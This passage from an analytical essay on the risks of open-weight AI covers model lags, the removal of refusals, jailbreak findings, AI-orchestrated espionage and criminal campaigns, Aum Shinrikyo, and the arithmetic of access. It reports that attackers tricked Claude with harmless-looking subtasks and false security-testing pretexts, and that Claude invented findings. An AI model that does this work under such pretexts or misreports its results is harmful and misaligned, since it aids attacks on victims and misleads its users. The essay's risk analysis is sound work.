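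Unreleased models make the true lag longer than any of these figures. The measurements start from the day a closed model becomes available, and its developer has it before then. Suppose that a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in July. The measured lag is three months, but the company has had the capability for six. Some models never go on general sale. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, and according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an open-weight model with similarly strong hacking abilities appeared about five months later. (They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and Epoch's scores put GLM-5.3 slightly below Mythos Preview.)

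Open-weight developers also have unpublished models, so the gap in skill between companies may be smaller than the gap between secret and free models. The gap between models matters more for proliferation because it determines how far the few holders of the best systems are ahead of everyone else.

### What runs on a gaming computer

The best open-weight models need a data centre, but smaller ones later reach similar performance. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months before. These smaller models had up to about 40 billion parameters, and the comparison used four measures, including graduate-level science questions and people's preferences between chatbots.

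Epoch warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be somewhat longer. The finding is also more than a year old, and the tests are weak evidence of how models perform on long tasks such as a 32-step network attack. Even if the real lag were two years, control over data centres could contain a capability only for a limited time, because a person who runs a model at home has no hosting company that could check their identity, record their requests or cut them off.

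### Why safeguards don't survive release

Refusals are the only safeguard that comes with downloaded weights. Training builds them into the weights, so the same access that lets people adapt a model to their own work also lets them undo the refusals.

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, even though no one had tampered with its refusals, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

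CAISI's results were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when the testers added publicly known "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get past refusals. But it never refused any of ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks on software without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones. The two sets of findings are compatible if the model's refusals depend heavily on a request's wording. In that case, the model would rarely refuse an attacker who described the work as routine security testing.

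CAISI treats its results as a minimum estimate of how easy misuse is, because it tested only what people can get through prompts. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can get around its safeguards, even those that held up in the tests. Most users will never try, and refusals may still deter a person with little skill who uses an unmodified copy. But one skilled person can remove the refusals and share the modified version for anyone to download.

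Closed models have weak safeguards too. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. When researchers report such a flaw, the company can fix it for all users at once. Z.ai can fix the service it runs and publish a safer version of GLM-5.2, but it cannot make anyone delete the old one.

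## Who gains access and what still limits them

Most people who download a powerful model use it for ordinary work, and many of those who want to do harm with it lack something that no model can provide. A harmful act requires four things: intent, knowledge, material resources such as money, equipment and ingredients, and enough organisation (labour, coordination and trust) to carry out the plan before the police find out.

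AI mainly supplies knowledge. It also supplies some organisation, because AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, can do work that used to take a team. But an agent can't make accomplices loyal, and it provides few material resources other than software or data. People usually already have the intent, although a capable tool may tempt someone who would otherwise have given up.

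Hacking is unusually easy for AI to help with because an intruder needs little beyond skill, a computer and an internet connection. Someone building a physical weapon also needs materials, premises and a long time to work unnoticed.

Free weights don't give everyone equal power, because each holder can run only as much AI as their hardware or budget allows. According to Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, an attacker could run GLM-5.2 privately on eight H200s, a type of data-centre chip. A successful gang could probably afford these, but most individuals would have to rent. AISI puts the cost of one long attempt at a simulated network attack at $46. At that price, a group with $10,000 could make about 217 attempts, while a government with $100 million could make more than two million. The government could attack thousands of networks at once and keep trying the well-defended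 ones, though it wouldn't be 10,000 times as dangerous, because breaking into the same network twice gains it little.

### Major and small states

Large countries met all four requirements long before AI. They employ hackers and weapons scientists, and they can keep a project going for years. AI lets them do more of this work, and do it faster.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Its operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and told Claude that they worked for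 security firms testing clients' defences. Claude then searched networks for weaknesses, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to intelligence officers.

Anthropic estimates Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. People still chose the targets and decided what to take. The percentage measures labour, so it doesn't show how much the group would have achieved without AI. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims.

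The group relied mostly on publicly available hacking tools, which led Anthropic to predict that others would copy the method. Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that they had. It covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including one involving a group that Anthropic links to the Russian state hackers known as Midnight Blizzard. This group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole technology from companies that supply drone parts. When security software recognised one of the group's malicious programs, AI agents rewrote it until the software no longer recognised it. In the past, defenders could slow such a group by publishing a new way to detect its tools, because its programmers then had to replace them by hand.

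Major states still need people who can act on what the AI steals. The Chinese group seems to have passed its access to other teams after the first break-ins. The risk of retaliation may also restrain states, even when an attack would be easy.

Many small states have had to buy surveillance tools and propaganda from private companies because they lack their own specialists. AI makes those services cheaper and lets a small agency do more of the work itself. Anthropic found a French advertising agency that used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites, with more than 250 fake social media accounts to comment on the stories. Some of the content suggested that the agency had customers with a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, though Anthropic found no sign that any government directed it. The sites published at least 8,913 articles, but most attracted little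 attention from real readers.

A small state that wants the most destructive weapons faces harder limits, since no model can supply enriched uranium. It may also struggle to buy enough chips to run AI on the scale a large country can. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* says that large companies and governments like those of the US and China will probably control the strongest systems. It says rogue states and terrorists are less likely to have AI capable of creating new weapons of mass destruction, though they might get it by theft, through open-weight models or by tricking a closed model into helping.

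### Criminal groups and lone attackers

Criminals could already buy stolen passwords and malicious software from one another, but the work of understanding each victim's systems well enough to find anything valuable often held them back. Anthropic describes several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it, who now use AI for much of this work. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left inside. In another case, the attackers went from a single stolen key to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In a third, a break-in at a software provider exposed data from roughly 200 of its customers.

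Some of these criminals also steal access to the AI they use. A company that builds a product on Claude has a secret key, which Anthropic uses to identify and bill the company. A thief with the key can run attacks at the company's expense, and the requests appear to come from the company. One ShinyHunters affiliate used a victim's key this way for about three weeks. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The criminal tried more than a dozen routes to the model, and all failed.

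Very small groups have also run large campaigns. Anthropic traced an espionage operation to Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha, two of whom were undergraduates. They targeted about 50 organisations and had AI search around the clock for unknown flaws in security products. One search produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking activist used stolen keys to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The activist tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14. AI agents took about 140,000 records from one of them, including people's political opinions. The activist then built a search engine, filled it with tens of millions of rows of stolen data and published it on the dark web, so that anyone could look up supporters of the targeted movement by name. A determined programmer could have built such a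 tool before, but would probably have needed colleagues or much more time.

Anthropic slightly overstates the case when it concludes from these incidents that intent, rather than sophistication, now separates state hackers from everyone else. The activist took political data and published it, while the Russian group compromised companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used the guests' details to pick out Ukrainian officials and drone makers. A patient operation like this still depends on an institution that knows which people matter and has a use for what they say.

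Attackers are also still limited by a lack of skill, though the skills that matter have changed. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that the most dangerous users stood out for their ability to coordinate AI agents, not for technical skill. By contrast, most of the accounts (67.3%) used AI to write malicious software, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Jason Baker, a consultant at the security firm GuidePoint, said in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* that much of the AI-written malicious code found in real attacks wasn't very good, and that few attackers yet had the skill to use AI on the scale they wanted.

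Criminals also need a way to turn stolen data into money without getting caught. In Anthropic's cases, people still controlled that step and chose the targets. AI lowers the cost of each attack but leaves the ransom about the same, so victims who were once too small to bother with become worth attacking.

### Why misuse of open-weight models is harder to see

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic monitoring its own customers. The company could reconstruct the attacks in detail because the requests passed through its servers, but it couldn't see what the same people did with other companies' models. It chose the most notable cases, which it says aren't typical.

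Saxe compares hacking with a hosted model to hiding in a panopticon, a prison where a guard can look into any cell. Attackers might open fake accounts and trick the model into helping, but the service logs their requests, so investigators can later learn their methods and targets. He thinks this risk kept many attackers from using AI agents seriously until GLM-5.2 appeared. Stolen keys make this monitoring less reliable, because investigators first have to separate the thief's requests from the customer's.

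When attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, no provider has such logs, so investigators have to start with the victim, who may have some of the malicious code and a record of network traffic. This evidence can show that someone broke in without showing whether they used AI, or which model. Investigators can get more evidence when attackers rent hardware or use a hosting company, if the company keeps records and someone requests them.

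Evidence about the criminal use of open-weight models is therefore limited. Within about a week of GLM-5.2's release, Axios reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around its refusals, sometimes just by claiming to be protecting a company from attack. An analyst at the security firm Halcyon told Axios that criminals could now build tools that they used to buy from each other. These accounts suggest that criminals have the interest and opportunity to use such models, but they don't document any attacks.

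Such attacks would be hard to document even if they were common, so a lack of documented cases does not show that they are rare. But criminals have reasons to keep using closed models, which are somewhat better and don't require users to run their own hardware. As long as stolen access to these models is easy to buy, criminals may not bother to download a large open one.

### Terrorist groups and the case of Aum Shinrikyo

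Terrorists have mostly used guns and conventional bombs. AI could help them plan attacks or write propaganda, but the greater fear is that it would help them make weapons capable of killing thousands. The best-documented attempt by a terrorist group to make such weapons was by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, long before modern AI. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted the end of the world and decided to hasten it. On 20 March 1995, the cult released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people. About 6,000 needed hospital treatment.

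In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the cult's weapons programmes, partly from interviews with former members on death row. Their account is less certain about biology than about chemistry, because the head of the biological programme never spoke to them.

Aum had strong intent and a lot of money. It spent about $7 million on a failed election campaign in 1990, and the University of Pittsburgh cites an estimate that it was worth about $1.5 billion by March 1995. Its inner circle included a physicist, a doctor, a virologist and a chemist. Danzig and colleagues found that it had little difficulty getting information or most of the materials it wanted. Even so, all of its biological attacks failed. The cult made possibly hundreds of tonnes of a supposedly poisonous liquid, and a member who slipped into a tank of it nearly drowned but didn't fall ill.

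Would better advice have changed this? The answer differs from one failure to the next.

| What went wrong | Would better advice have cured it? |
|---|---|
| The head of the biological programme lacked practical skill with bacteria | Partly |
| Members couldn't work out why attacks had failed | Probably, if their leaders had listened |
| Home-made equipment kept breaking down | Partly, though secrecy discouraged buying better equipment |
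| The cult probably never had a dangerous enough organism | Mostly not |
| Senior members overruled the best chemist | No |
| Fear of the police interrupted the work | No |

Danzig and colleagues distinguish knowledge available in books from skill acquired only through practice. They compare producing biological agents to playing a sport or speaking a foreign language. Aum's chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, learned most of what he needed from scientific papers, so an AI adviser might have added little for someone with his training. It could help someone without that training more. Aum's biologist also read the literature, but he had studied viruses, and reading didn't teach him to work with bacteria. Danzig said in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab."

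AI may narrow that gap. 80,000 Hours cites a study in which several models outscored human virologists on a test of virology questions. Even with good answers, though, someone still has to do the work.

Advice would probably have helped Aum most in working out why its attacks failed. The head of the biological programme blamed the spraying equipment, while others blamed the bacteria, and Aum couldn't ask an independent expert without revealing what it was doing. Any such group has to choose between safety from informers and access to skilled people, and Aum mostly relied on people it already trusted. An open-weight model eases this dilemma because a group can consult it privately. If the group used a closed model, the company might notice its questions.

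Other failures happened even though someone in the cult knew better. In April 1994, Tsuchiya objected to a production method he considered inferior to his own. A superior reprimanded him, and the cult used the method anyway. The head of the biological programme kept his position through repeated failures, partly because of his religious standing and his success at raising money. Leaders like these might trust an AI's advice more than a junior colleague's, but they might equally ignore it or keep asking until they got the answer they wanted.

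The police disrupted Aum even though they did little to investigate it. In 1990 they arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Bleek writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult took this as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. In 1995 the threat of another raid led it to attack the Tokyo subway before it was ready, and Danzig and colleagues believe that a fully prepared attack would have killed far more people.

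Bleek, who worked on the early stages of their research, argues that the biological programme had so many problems that solving one would only have exposed the next. This is reassuring if AI can help with just one or two of them, but less so if it can help at every stage.

Aum also kept trying. One of its doctors believed that it would have mass-produced sarin within a few more years. As a rule of thumb, Danzig and colleagues suggest that a terrorist needs days to make a conventional bomb, weeks for a chemical weapon, months for a biological one and years for a nuclear one. Each additional month gives the police another chance to notice. If AI reduces trial and error, it also reduces the time police have to stop an attack, even if the group's other weaknesses remain.

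Most terrorist groups have much less money than Aum did, and a lone attacker usually has even less. A lone attacker avoids quarrels over rank and can't be betrayed by an accomplice, but has to obtain all the materials and do all the physical work. AI agents that can break into 14 organisations still can't do laboratory work without equipment.

### Hospitals, small firms, researchers and defenders

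Legitimate users far outnumber all these attackers, and their projects have the same four requirements. A hospital already has a lawful purpose, trained staff and suppliers willing to sell to it. It often lacks specialised knowledge, such as how to write software that connects two of its record systems, and knowledge is the requirement AI is best at meeting. The same advice may therefore be more useful to a hospital than to a terrorist who is also short of materials and trustworthy colleagues.

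Hospitals can use closed models for much of this work, but open-weight models let them keep patients' records on their own machines, if they can afford the hardware and someone to maintain it. A small firm can choose the cheapest host for an open-weight model and move to another if the price rises. Researchers can examine and alter the weights, but they may still lack the compute for large experiments.

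Security staff benefit from the same abilities that attackers do. Anthropic used Claude to analyse data from its investigation of the Chinese espionage campaign, and the security company Graphistry told Axios that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it would recommend for work approaching the level of the best closed models. But defenders still have to fix the weaknesses they find. A hospital's security team may need permission to shut down a system that doctors are using, and a small firm may have no security team.

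Saxe argues that governments should worry less about keeping the best models from attackers and more about getting them to defenders and the companies that build their tools. He accepts that some attackers would then gain access too. His argument mainly supports wider access to hosted models, where the provider can still watch for misuse. It gives much less support to publishing the weights of the most capable models, since he says that freely available weights allow attackers to work unseen.

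## Why the number of people with access matters

Suppose one in a million people with access to a powerful AI system would use it to kill as many people as possible. A group of 100 people with access almost certainly wouldn't include such a person, but a group of ten million would probably include about ten. The argument that wide access leads to catastrophe rests mainly on this difference, and it doesn't assume that many people are dangerous.

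Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, made an early version of the argument in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He wrote that the nuclear weapons of the twentieth century required rare materials and secret information, and that chemical and biological weapons usually required large facilities. He expected that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would not require rare materials or large facilities, so individuals with the right knowledge could cause "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". More than 26 years later, no individual is known to have killed on that scale with any of these technologies. Joy may have overestimated what people can do with knowledge but without equipment and practice, or his prediction may still come true.

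### Easy nukes and the vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument further in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by imagining that a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough to build a nuclear bomb. In reality, after the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, building a bomb turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

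Bostrom imagines a world where people could easily make nuclear bombs from glass and metal. In that world, Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If the US government had banned nuclear physics, students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. No government could have confiscated all the world's glass and metal. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities. He thinks the real world avoided this through luck, because nuclear bombs happened to be hard to make.

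Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from carrying out illegal acts. No reliable mechanism makes countries cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

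Applied to AI, the argument has five premises:

1. An AI system lets one person or a small group cause devastation, for example by making some other weapon easy to build.
2. Very many people hold the system, and nobody can take it back.
3. A small share of them want to cause devastation and will try.
4. Some attempts get past the police and other defences.
5. One success, or a series of them, is enough to devastate civilisation.

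### The arithmetic of access

Let *N* be the number of holders, *p* the chance that any one of them attempts a catastrophic attack in a given year, and *s* the chance that an attempt succeeds. Each holder then has a chance *ps* of causing a catastrophe that year. If holders act independently, the chance that none of them does so is (1 − *ps*)ᴺ. When *ps* is tiny, the chance that at least one does is therefore very close to

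yearly risk = 1 − exp(−*Nps*).

The product *Nps* is the number of successful attacks to expect in a year. The table shows what happens if one holder in a million tries each year and one attempt in ten succeeds. These values of *p* and *s* are illustrations, not estimates.

| Holders (*N*) | Expected successes a year (*Nps*) | Yearly risk | Time until a catastrophe is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
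| 100 | 0.00001 | 1 in 100,000 | About 69,000 years |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | About 690 years |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | About 7 years |
| 100,000,000 | 10 | Over 99.99% | About 25 days |

Multiplying *p* or *s* by ten would raise the risk as much as multiplying *N* by ten. *N* gets special attention because it can change quickly. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the number of holders can grow from a few hundred to many thousands within days, whereas human motives change slowly.

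Sotos (2019) reached a similar formula in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* while studying how many alien civilisations might be sending signals. That number depends partly on how long civilisations last once biotechnology gives thousands or millions of individuals the power to end them. In the model, *E* people have this power and each has a yearly chance *P* of using it successfully, so half of all civilisations end within about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years. If a million people have the power and each has a one-in-a-billion yearly chance, half of civilisations end within about 700 years.

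*E* × *P* plays the same role as *Nps*. The table's figure for a million holders is only seven years because it is based on each having a chance of one in ten million rather than one in a billion. Few people could tell from experience which of these tiny chances is closer to the truth, but civilisation would have a hundred times as long with the lower one.

Even when *N* is small, restricting access helps only if the remaining holders are unlikely to attack. Bostrom also describes a "safe first strike" world, in which whoever attacks first with nuclear weapons survives relatively unscathed, so fear alone could push an ordinary government into attacking. If nine governments each had a 0.5% chance of starting such a war every year, the yearly risk would be about 4.4%.

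### How well-meaning developers can increase *N*

Millions of people can get a dangerous model only if someone releases it, and that person may have good intentions. Suppose that 20 developers can each build a model that would do more harm than good if its weights were published. Each developer studies the risks carefully but has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that release is safe and publishing the weights. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

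When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It resembles the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner may have paid more than any other bidder thought the item was worth (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*). The unilateralist's curse can occur without greed or malice, even when the group's average judgement is sound.

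In their model, each agent estimates the value of an action with a random error. If the action's harm is as large as a typical error (one standard deviation), a single agent wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%. The curse does no damage when the action is beneficial, because then it is good that a single agent can make it happen. So the model shows that harmful releases will happen too often, but not whether a given release is harmful.

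Bostrom and colleagues propose that agents in this position should hold back more than their own judgement suggests. They could pool their evidence, follow existing laws or take a majority vote. In the example of the 20 developers, a majority would make the wrong choice only if at least 11 made the same mistake, and the chance of that happening independently is less than one in a billion.

Real developers' mistakes aren't independent, because they use similar tests and read the same research. If a test misses a danger, many of them will miss it together. This makes the 64% figure too high. If all 20 shared every error, the chance of a wrongful release would be just 5%. The vote would also be much less protective, since it would fail in that same 5% of cases. On the other hand, developers face the decision again with every new model, and some have commercial reasons to publish.

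A different objection is that people who defy the consensus have often been right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that unilateral action usually does more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War and would probably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. They accept that such acts may have benefited humanity overall, perhaps because most people used to be too deferential. They also suspect that successes are easier to remember than failures, such as a landowner's release of rabbits in Australia in 1859 for hunting.

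The rabbits are the better comparison for model weights, because neither can be recalled once released. A developer who wrongly withholds a model loses some benefits but can still publish it later, whereas wrongly publishing it can't be undone. This is a reason to require more evidence for releasing a model than for delaying its release.

### Would-be attackers are not a random sample

The formula assumes that every holder is equally likely to attack. Bostrom makes a similar assumption when he argues that a randomly selected person has some small chance of wanting mass destruction, whether from hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. But the people who hold a model are not a random sample. Most want to write software or run a business, and a determined attacker may try harder than they do to get a model.

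If so, the first thousand uncontrolled copies might reach many of the people who would misuse them, and the next million might reach few more, so *p* would fall as *N* grows. Ten times as many downloads may therefore not mean ten times the risk. This is much less reassuring about the decision to publish weights in the first place, because publication makes the model available to every attacker who wants it. The formula may even understate the danger of moving from 100 vetted holders to open release, since vetting removes some of the people most likely to attack.

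Willingness also depends on the chance of success. A month after GPT-4 came out in 2023, a developer used it to run an agent called ChaosGPT with the goal of "destroying humanity", according to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit. The agent compiled research on nuclear weapons and wrote tweets, but had no means of achieving its goal. The episode suggests that someone will try almost anything at least once, but it is weak evidence about *p* for a system that could really do it, because a person who finds such an experiment amusing might be horrified if it worked. Other people who would like to cause mass death may never have tried because it looked hopeless, and they would be more likely to try if it got easier.

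*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) includes this effect in a more detailed version of the model. Righetti, a researcher at the nonprofit GovAI, estimates the risk that a lone attacker or very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. He assumes that about 0.3 in a million people with a doctorate in laboratory biology would try to make such a virus in a given year. For people with a first degree in science or engineering, he assumes 0.03 in a million, which he doubles if AI makes the work easier.

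A successful attack could also raise *p*. Bostrom expects that one attack would give the idea to many people who would never have thought of it themselves.

### Attempts may all fail for the same reason

If every attempt fails, *s* is zero and the number of people with access makes no difference. All of Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed, and other groups may keep failing in the same way, however good their advice is.

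The usual reply is that a small *s* can still produce a serious risk when *N* is large. With a million holders, one of whom tries each year, a success rate of one in a thousand gives a yearly risk of 0.1%. That is small compared with 9.5%, but high for an event that could kill millions of people. *s* may also rise, because models improve and attackers can learn from earlier failures.

Both the objection and the reply assume that the success rate *s* is known, but nobody knows whether a given kind of attack can work. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it never works and a 10% chance that it always does. The average success rate is still one in ten. With a million holders and one attempt a year, the risk of catastrophe in the first year is 9.5% if each attempt succeeds or fails independently, and 6.3% if either all attempts work or none do. Over 50 years, the risk is about 99% in the first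 case but only 10% in the second, because repeating a method that cannot work adds no risk.

The claim that catastrophe is only a matter of time assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently of each other. This is probably the weakest part of the mathematics, because attempts face the same obstacles and defences. Those obstacles can also disappear for everyone at once. If a new model solved the one step that had defeated every attacker, the chance of success, *s*, would jump for all of them, and even a long record of failed attacks would not have helped anyone predict it.

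Better detection would lower *s*, and also *p* if it deterred people. Righetti assumes that the authorities would catch or stop about two-thirds of attackers with a biology doctorate and a third of the others. If they stopped 90% of the others instead, the risk from that group would fall by about 85%. That is a large gain for one policy, but a change in access can have a much larger effect. Going from 100 holders to a million multiplies the risk by 10,000, and the authorities would have to stop 99.99% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded to cancel that increase.

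Bostrom concludes that general protection against such technologies would require constant surveillance of everyone, which has serious dangers of its own. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable to small groups, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. If he is right, as societies become richer and more advanced, their defences reduce *s* about as fast as new tools raise it. The record so far is consistent with that view, but it comes from a period in which few people had the most destructive abilities.

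Bostrom also describes narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody else needs a machine that makes it. A hosted AI model is similar, because people can use it without having a copy. Both arrangements reduce the number of people who can act unobserved without reducing the number who benefit.

### When one success is not enough

How many successes it would take to end civilisation depends on the weapon. Bostrom compares two weapons that would each take five semi-skilled people a year to make. The first is a single bulky nuclear device with a small yield, and he thinks most cities would probably survive in a world where that was possible. The second is a disease that could kill billions from a single release, and in that world he expects civilisation to last only a few years. Since the work is equally hard, the difference comes entirely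 from how much harm one success does.

Suppose it takes 100 successful attacks to cause devastation. With a million holders and the values in the table, one attack succeeds every ten years on average, so the hundredth would come after about 1,000 years. Society would have about a decade to recover and adapt after each successful attack. With 100 million holders, ten attacks would succeed each year, and the hundredth would come after about a decade. Weapons that do moderate harm therefore threaten civilisation only if they are extremely easy to use and very widely held.

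Even then, after the first few attacks, governments would raid suspects, control materials and probably restrict AI itself, which would lower all three parameters. Copycats would have the opposite effect. In Bostrom's story of easy nukes, governments respond with harsh punishments and strict surveillance, but many cities are still lost because the glass and metal needed are everywhere. Published model weights would be about as hard to confiscate, although the other things an attacker needs might not be.

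The value of *s* also depends on what counts as success. An attacker with a capable hacking model may have a good chance of shutting down a hospital but almost no chance of shutting down a country. Righetti's central estimate is that an engineered epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. That would be one of the worst attacks in history, but it is far below Bostrom's threshold of 15% of humanity, which is more than a billion people. Combining *s* for one of these events with the damage from another produces an alarming but meaningless estimate.

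### What experts expect

Most of the published estimates that fit this model concern biology. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Righetti had six experts and five "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) check his estimates. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people about the chance of an outbreak in 2028, caused deliberately or by accident, that kills 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage.

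| Whose estimate | Yearly risk at the starting point | Yearly risk if AI helps much more |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Righetti's reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The right-hand column rests on a different assumption in each study. Righetti supposes that AI helps an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers with their plans. The number of people who could carry out the attack rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, while the risk rises only about sevenfold. The newcomers are less likely to try than the specialists who could already do it, so his figures support the objection that attackers are not a random sample, but they also support the basic argument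 because the risk still rises a great deal.

Righetti's estimate of 981,000 capable people is close to the million holders in the worked example, but his estimate of the yearly risk is 1% rather than 9.5%. On his estimates, each capable person is therefore about a tenth as likely to cause a catastrophe as each holder in the example. His 90% range for the yearly risk is 0.15% to 13%, so the example's 9.5% is within it, near the top.

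In the survey by Parry and colleagues, forecasters gave their higher estimate for a scenario in which AI makes novices five times as likely to complete a set of laboratory tasks. They thought this would only about double the risk, presumably because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill. They also lowered their starting estimate from 0.3% to 0.2% after learning that AI models from mid-2025 had given novices no significant help in a real trial. That is a sensible response to one trial, but the models tested are now well over a year old.

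Estimates that cover more than biology are higher. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts about 24 kinds of risk. On average, the experts gave a 21% chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took extra precautions, and 12% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective ones. If the risk is the same in each of five years, those figures are equivalent to about 4.6% and 2.5% a year.

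Much of the gap between these figures and the biological ones comes from the definition of a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues count a financial loss of over $100 billion, which a wave of hacking could cause without killing anyone. They also include attacks by states, which would be possible even if few people had access. Forecasting tournaments that asked about far deadlier events, such as the death of 800 million people, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Experts may also exaggerate dangers in the field they chose to study.

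Agreement is weakest on the worst outcomes. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites a survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the existential risk from AI as a whole, including the risk that people lose control of it. The median estimate was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of estimates ranged from 0% to 70%.

People disagreed almost as much about the narrower question of an outbreak in 2028. Before they saw the trial's results, the middle half of the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues gave answers from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Little of that disagreement can be about *N*, since anyone can look up roughly how many people have a biology degree. The forecasters had to guess how many of those people would try to start an epidemic and how many would manage it.

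## Added risk, and the evidence on biological weapons

Forecasts of engineered epidemics differ so much partly because nobody knows how much AI would help an attacker. Researchers call this help "uplift", meaning how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. When a developer is deciding whether to publish a model, the usual question is how much risk the release would add beyond what existing models, the internet and other tools already allow. This added risk is called marginal risk.

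Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for assessing it:

1. Describe the threat, including who would attack, with what resources and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition.
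6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The added risk varies with the threat. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable added risk from fake sexual images of real people, because free image models made them much easier to produce and could run on a phone. They found little added risk from automated searches for software flaws, but that was in early 2024, and models have since become far better at hacking. They also checked seven published analyses of misuse and found that six were incomplete. On biology, they pointed out that accurate information a model gives about dangerous pathogens may already be on the internet, and that a lack of information may not be what stops attackers.

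The framework doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

### Added to what?

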